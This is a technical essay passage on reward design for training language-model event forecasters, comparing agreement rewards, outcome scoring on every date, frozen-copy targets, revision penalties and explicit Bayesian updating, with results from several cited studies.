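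The frozen copy can also pass on its mistakes. Suppose it makes only half of each warranted revision. If its forecast before the inflation figures was the correct 30%, it moves to 55% or 17.5% after them. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, those still average 30%, so the 1 March forecast is correct. If its forecast before the figures was 50%, it moves to 65% or 27.5%, and the 1 March forecast settles at 40%. Replacing the copy with a better one from time to time would help, but it would also let the target move again.

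Running the copy takes extra computation, but not much if the model in training makes many attempts at each question anyway. The larger drawback is that one-way training does not improve the later forecast, whose accuracy has to come from somewhere else.

One-way training worked on Maystre and colleagues' half-read texts, but nobody seems to have tried it on dated event forecasts. The closest existing example of a frozen later forecaster is Turtel and colleagues' resolver, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that reads news from after the forecast date and decides whether the event happened. The resolver never sees the trained model's forecasts and its weights never change, so its errors add noise that the trained model can't influence. It would be a frozen later forecaster if it gave a probability on 10 March instead of a verdict in June.

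### Hiding the earlier forecast

One-way training doesn't stop a model from copying its earlier forecast from the prompt. Removing that forecast from the prompt prevents copying and exposes errors that copying would have hidden. But the model can still work out roughly the same answer from the March evidence, so rewarding the later forecast for agreement would still do harm.

Making each forecast independently means repeating research, which a notebook like Forecast-Dojo's avoids. But independent forecasts can run at the same time, which makes training faster. In *AlphaBet*, each training step took about 2.3 times as long with a notebook as without one.

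A compromise would keep the dated evidence and the open questions but delete the probability. It would also have to delete verbal hints, since "a cut still looks unlikely" conveys most of the same information as "30%". *AlphaBet* doesn't test this version, because its notebook has to contain a probability assessment, and the model loses reward if that assessment disagrees with its forecast.

Other people's current forecasts can include news that came out after the model made its own. A market price from 10 March, for example, reflects news that traders have read since the model's forecast on 1 March. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, put the market price into the prompt as an explicit anchor and found that it substantially improved forecasts on prediction-market questions.

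A forecaster that can't see its old forecast could also overreact to news, as Gemma did to opposing advice in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment when its earlier answer was hidden. Only scoring forecasts against outcomes would correct that.

### Scoring every date on the outcome

In the straight-line path derived earlier, only the last forecast had to answer to the outcome, and the others could drift toward it in equal steps. Scoring all of them removes most of that freedom, even if a two-way agreement term stays in place. Give each forecast a Brier score with weight 1 and each gap between neighbours a weight of w = 1. With 30% before the news, 80% as the right answer and four forecasts to make, the best paths are:

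| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last forecast scored | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Every forecast scored | 61% | 73% | 77% | 79% |

The first response rises from 20% of the warranted revision to 62%. Lowering the weight on agreement now also helps. With w = 0.1, the first response is about 92% of the warranted revision. It could never exceed 25% when only the last forecast was scored. With no agreement term, every forecast should be 80%.

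*AlphaBet* drops the agreement term and trains GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events. Each event had at least three forecast dates, giving 3,965 forecasting tasks in total. On each date the model could search a news archive cut off at that date, read articles and run calculations before giving its probabilities. All the training events came after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

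The reward for each forecast is the negative of its Brier score, plus a format term. The format term is zero for a valid answer and negative for a malformed answer or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The model makes 16 attempts at each question-date pair. Training subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward, then makes the above-average attempts more likely.

Forecasts of the same event on different dates share one outcome, so they don't supply independent evidence about how the world works. The reward is still sound, because on each date the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability that the evidence then supports, whatever it forecast on the other dates.

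The test used 230 later events with 797 forecast dates. Brier scores here run from 0 (best) to 2:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Top choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Trained on every date, with notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% |
| Trained on every date, no notebook | 0.626 | 50.5% |
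| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% |

The single-date version used the same events and the same number of training updates, with the dates spread evenly over early, middle and late stages. Training on every date beat it by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. This is good evidence for scoring early forecasts, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to revise, because without a notebook it treated every date as a separate task and never saw a sequence. Some of the gain may come from training on almost four times as many different tasks.

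The scores with and without the notebook, 0.630 and 0.626, differ by much less than the uncertainty in either, which is about 0.05 each way. The researchers suggest that the notebook version did slightly worse because training didn't reward the notebook for helping later forecasts, but they didn't test this. The two versions also used different batch sizes. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the notebook-trained model did somewhat worse (0.545 against 0.528), but it was tested without a notebook. Neither comparison provides much evidence about anchoring.

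*AlphaBet* splits a forecaster's avoidable loss into two parts that match two kinds of stickiness. The *information gap* is the loss from not finding available evidence, and the *reporting gap* is the loss from misjudging the evidence found. In the rate-cut question, an agent that never looks for the inflation figures has an information gap of 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale, while an agent that reads them but makes only a fifth of the warranted revision has a reporting gap of 0.08. Scoring forecasts against the outcome penalises both gaps, so it gives the model an incentive to search for evidence and to revise its forecast.

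Training seems to have improved both the model's searching and its forecasting from the articles it finds. The researchers saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found and gave them to models that couldn't search. All of these models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one.

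More than half of that 0.06 was present when the models saw only the question. The rest is the experiment's closest measure of a response to news. Reading the untrained model's articles improved the untrained model's score by 0.099 and the trained model's by 0.123. But a model can use evidence poorly by overreacting or underreacting to it, so the difference doesn't show whether k rose or fell. The researchers didn't measure revisions, though their dated forecasts would make it possible.

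Training a forecaster without search may weaken its use of search. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with OpenForecaster, a method in which the model practises on a fixed set of passages and can't look for more. When the trained model could search in the test, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score was 0.765, worse than the untrained model's.

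GRPO, the standard training method, can also distort the reward because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose the right answer is 30% and the group's 16 attempts cluster around 30%. If the event happens, the attempts are far from the outcome, so small differences between them change the Brier score more than they would if it didn't happen. Dividing by the spread removes this difference, which gives the more likely outcome too much influence. According to the formula in *AlphaBet*, training then pulls the forecast toward about 16%, and that target falls further as the forecast moves toward it.

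In the experiment, models trained with the division became overconfident. After 39 steps, their Brier score was 0.763, compared with 0.673 for models trained without it. Invalid answers accounted for some of that difference, but the division also worsened the Brier score among valid answers, even though the models' top choices were right about as often. A designer who saw only that such a model made large revisions might mistake them for responsiveness.

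The main drawbacks of this design are the wait for outcomes and the heavy computation. A run of 120 steps took about 62 hours on 136 high-end processors. Turtel and colleagues got their 27% improvement in Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model improved its score by only 3%, so most of the gain came from better judgment rather than steadier answers. Because the experiment used only one forecast per event, it provides no evidence about revisions.

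### Rewarding movement

If an agreement reward makes forecasts move too little, a bonus for moving looks like the natural antidote. Let the later forecast earn a bonus of c times its squared revision. With a correct earlier forecast, the best later forecast minimises

w(p1 − p0)² + (p1 − q1)² − c(p1 − p0)²

which gives

k = 1 / (1 + w − c)

Setting c equal to w brings k to 1 only because the two terms cancel, and removing the reward for agreeing with the later forecast would be a simpler way to do the same thing. If c is larger than w, the forecaster overreacts. Once c reaches 1 + w, the formula has no optimum and the forecast goes to 0% or 100%.

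The balance becomes much more delicate when few questions have outcomes. If a fraction f of them do, k = f / (f + w − c). With w = 1:

| Bonus weight c | k, every question resolved | k, one in ten resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 2 |

When one question in ten has an outcome, setting c 5% too high makes the forecaster move its forecast twice as far as it should. The bonus fails because it rewards any movement, even when no news supports it.

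### Penalising a slope

A better penalty would respond to movement that is too small for the evidence. The regression of the later error on the revision offers a way to build one. What follows is a construction, and apparently nobody has tried it. Over a batch of resolved questions, estimate the slope b, which is (1 − k)/k when the earlier forecasts are correct, and add

penalty = λ × max(0, b)²

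where λ sets the strength. At k = 0.5 the slope is 1 and the penalty is λ. At k = 0.8 the slope is 0.25 and the penalty is only λ/16. It vanishes at k = 1, and unlike the bonus it doesn't reward going further. Above 1 the slope is negative, so the Brier score alone has to restrain overreaction.

The penalty doesn't work for a forecaster that never updates. At k = 0 there are no revisions, so the slope is zero divided by zero. A programmer would probably fix this by adding a small constant to the denominator, but the penalty for never updating would then be zero. With a constant of 0.001 in the rate-cut question, the penalty is highest at a k of about 0.08, so a forecaster with a lower k could reduce its penalty by updating even less.

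Replacing the revision with the gap between a fresh forecast and the old one (f − p0) fixes this. The slope is then 1 − k, so a forecaster that never updates receives the largest penalty. The fresh forecast must come from a second forecaster that does its own research and is good enough to trust.

Noise is a problem for both versions. In a batch of 32 questions like the rate-cut one, the estimated slope for a perfectly responsive forecaster has a standard error of 0.15 to 0.2. The estimate would be positive about half the time, and each time the penalty would push a correct forecaster to overreact. A running average over many batches would reduce the noise but respond more slowly to changes in the model. Large and small gaps would also need separate slopes so that opposite errors don't cancel, which would leave less data for each slope.

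Reinforcement learning also needs a reward for each answer, but the slope is one number for a whole batch. A program could recompute the slope without each answer and base that answer's reward on the difference, but removing a single answer would change the slope very little. It may be more practical for the designer to monitor the slope and change something else in the training when it indicates a problem.

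### Sparing justified revisions

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a stability penalty but exempting justified revisions. Their basic score penalizes both inaccuracy and differences between successive forecasts. They used it to train simple seasonal models on 414 hourly series from the M4 competition. In the median series, forecasts of the same hour varied 16% less than those of conventionally trained models. The error one hour ahead rose by 3.9%, while errors from three hours ahead onward fell by up to about 6%.

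The new models were trained to predict 24 hours at once, while the conventional ones were trained to predict only the next hour. The longer training horizon could by itself explain the better long-range forecasts, so the stability penalty may reduce accuracy more than it appears to.

Ma and colleagues recognise that their penalty treats all revisions alike. If a cold snap raises demand for winter clothes, the forecaster should revise upward, but the penalty still applies. They suggest calculating the smallest revision that would have been equally accurate and penalising only the excess, but leave this to future work.

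A revision's excess is how much further it moved the forecast than the smallest equally accurate revision would have. Suppose a shop's forecast of coat sales rises from 10,000 to 13,000, and the shop sells 12,000. A forecast of 11,000 would have been just as close and moved 2,000 less, so the excess is 2,000. On a single yes-or-no question, the excess is always zero, because once the outcome is known, each Brier score corresponds to exactly one probability and no other revision would have been equally accurate.

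The exemption works better when it is applied to average accuracy over many questions. In the idealised derivation, forecasters with k = 1.2 and k = 0.8 are equally accurate, so only the one with k = 1.2 would be penalised, for its excess movement. The penalty would then discourage overreaction, and the outcome score could raise a low k to 1 without the penalty working against it. But deciding which revisions were accurate requires knowing the outcomes, so the exemption isn't available for unresolved questions, where an agreement reward does the most damage.

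Another untested proposal is to train on the Martingale Score. He et al. suggest this as a test of their measure, because if training improved both the score and the Brier score, that would be new evidence that the measure tracks good reasoning. But such training could make stickiness worse. The score is the slope from regressing belief changes on starting beliefs, so halving every change halves the score. A model with entrenched beliefs could improve its score by correcting them or by updating less in general, and a model that never updated would get a perfect score of zero. Such training would therefore also need a strong score based on actual outcomes.

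### Teaching the update

All these designs leave the model to discover the right response from noisy rewards. In an artificial task, a program can compute the right response and show it to the model. Qiu, Sha and colleagues took this approach in 2025, according to He and colleagues, and called it Bayesian teaching. Qiu's team found that over several rounds of interaction, language models don't update their beliefs about a user's preferences as Bayes' rule requires, and trained models to copy the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

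The teacher is useful for forecasting because its answer has k = 1 by construction and doesn't depend on luck. After the inflation figures, the outcome gives a training target of 100% four times in five and 0% otherwise, while the ideal reasoner's answer is 80% every time. The model can therefore learn from far fewer examples, and it learns the size of the update as well as its direction.

This training requires an environment where the right answer can be computed, such as a deck of cards or a simulated user. Nobody can calculate the exact probability of a central bank's decision given a week of news. A model might learn the arithmetic of updating perfectly and still misjudge how much an inflation report should change its forecast. The tests in the earlier section could show whether the training carries over to event forecasts by measuring k before and after it.

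### Computing the update

Software can also do the final arithmetic instead of the model. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model labels how strongly each piece of evidence supports each possible answer. For each label, it receives the question and that piece of evidence, but no other evidence and no running forecast. The software then uses fixed rules to turn the labels into likelihoods and Bayes' rule to combine them with a starting probability, or *prior*.

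In the rate-cut question, the prior is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If the model estimates that the inflation figures are 9.3 times as likely with a cut coming as without one, the odds become 4 to 1 and the forecast is 80%. The model has no old forecast to copy when it makes that estimate, so it can't anchor on one. But it can still misjudge the evidence. If it estimates 3 instead of 9.3, the formula gives 56%, and k is about 0.5. A forecaster that underrates strong news is therefore as sticky under this design as it was before.

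Chen and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of giving a model all the evidence at once and asking for a forecast. Both methods used the same evidence. The new method improved the Brier score for three of five models and left it slightly worse for the other two. In a more detailed comparison on part of the data:

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence at once | 0.269 | 0.184 |
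| All evidence at once, same prior, average of two answers | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| One item at a time | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| One item at a time, no prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| One item at a time, duplicates kept | 0.230 | 0.158 |

The last row matters for repeated forecasts. If a program counted the March evidence in its March forecast and again in its April forecast, it would count that evidence twice. Counting the inflation figures twice raises the rate-cut forecast from 80% to 97%.

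In another check, they halved the strength of all the evidence, much as a sticky forecaster would. In the rate-cut question, this would turn the correct 80% into 57%. Yet the Brier score worsened only from 0.206 to 0.217, and doubling the strength worsened it to 0.214. Accuracy is again a weak guide to whether a forecaster updates enough.

The method increased the number of tokens per forecast from about 5,700 to 11,500, and the slowest forecasts took more than twice as long. It starts from a finished collection of evidence, so it can't help an agent that stopped searching. The experiments also didn't follow a question from one date to the next.

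Murphy also tested an explicit Bayesian update and got the opposite result. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't. A formula converted the two ratings into a likelihood ratio, which was used to update the forecast. On 80 questions, with all methods replaying the same searches, the best of several versions of this method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Letting the model state its own probability after each step scored 70.4, and the prior alone scored 63.1.

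The formula can explain some of this. The ratings limit any single ratio to 21, and the best version multiplied the logarithm of each ratio by 0.35 so that overlapping evidence wouldn't be counted too many times. One search could therefore multiply the odds by at most 2.9. Starting from 30%, the strongest possible news would raise the forecast to 55%, so this procedure couldn't have made the rate-cut revision in one step. Murphy chose the 0.35 to suit these same questions, which if anything makes the method look better than it is.

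The two studies used different models, questions and ways of asking about evidence. Murphy's baseline was also an agent that had updated step by step, which is harder to beat than a single reading of all the evidence. Together, the studies suggest that how well explicit updating works depends heavily on how well the model judges each item of evidence and how the program handles overlap between items.

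### Structured beliefs

The other system in that comparison is Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. At every step of its research, it writes down a probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open, then decides what to look up next. It does not use Bayes' rule or any other formula to update the probability.

Keeping this record raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 (an estimated change of −0.4). On market questions, it also made the two Gemini models' repeated forecasts much more consistent, cutting the typical spread between runs from about 10 percentage points to 3. The record gave these models the consistency that an agreement reward is supposed to bring, without training or a loss of accuracy.

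The record keeps the last probability in view, so it could cause anchoring during a single research session. One example that Murphy prints looks like a delayed response. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the forecast jumped from 5% to 65% after the agent found the executive order on the name. It stayed at 65% through several more searches, even though one suggested that the site used static maps, which are slow to change. It fell to 28% only when the agent submitted its answer, with no new search. The site did not show the name by the deadline. One run can't establish a pattern, but a designer could look for one by comparing when evidence enters the record with when the probability moves.

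*AlphaBet* tried the same record with GLM-4.5-Air, without training the model. The record lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.671 on the 0-to-2 scale, though part of the improvement came from averaging four runs. Outcome training on every date reached 0.626.

### One complete training step

Several of these parts could be combined in a training step that uses a batch of resolved and unresolved questions, with two forecast dates for each question. This combination is untested.

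The model in training first forecasts each question 16 times as of 1 March, using only news available by then. For resolved questions, it also makes 16 forecasts as of 10 March, starting each one afresh without its old probability. A frozen copy then does its own research as of 10 March and forecasts each unresolved question twice, and the program averages the two answers into a target, f.

The rewards are:

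| | Resolved questions | Unresolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March answers | −(p0 − Y)² | −w(p0 − f)² |
| 10 March answers | −(p1 − Y)² | no training |

Answers given on 10 March earn no reward for agreement. If only one question in ten has resolved, the model has fewer examples from which to learn the later forecasts, but the reward doesn't push their k below 1. Because the frozen copy never reads the model's notes, the model can't move the target closer to its own answer by leaving awkward questions out of them.

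Next, the program subtracts the average reward of each group of attempts and doesn't divide by the spread. To see why this works, take three attempts at an unresolved rate-cut question, with w = 1. The target f is 80% a third of the time and 5% two thirds of the time:

| Answer on 1 March | Relative reward if f = 80% | Relative reward if f = 5% | Average | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
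| 20% | −0.103 | +0.047 | −0.003 | +0.34 |
| 30% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.14 |
| 40% | +0.097 | −0.053 | −0.003 | −0.47 |

On average, training favours the correct answer, 30%. On any one question, it favours 20% or 40%, so the step size must be small enough for the two to average out. Dividing by the spread would make training favour 20% instead and keep pushing the forecast down toward 5%, the median of the targets.

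After the update, the designer asks the model a fixed set of resolved 10 March questions that it never trains on, with the same articles each time. If the answers have moved toward the 1 March forecasts, the agreement reward is affecting forecasts it wasn't meant to change, because the weights are shared. As a second check, the designer can regress the later error on the gap between the frozen copy's forecast and the old one, though the slope is reliable only with many questions. If the slope turns positive, the designer can lower w or train on more resolved questions.
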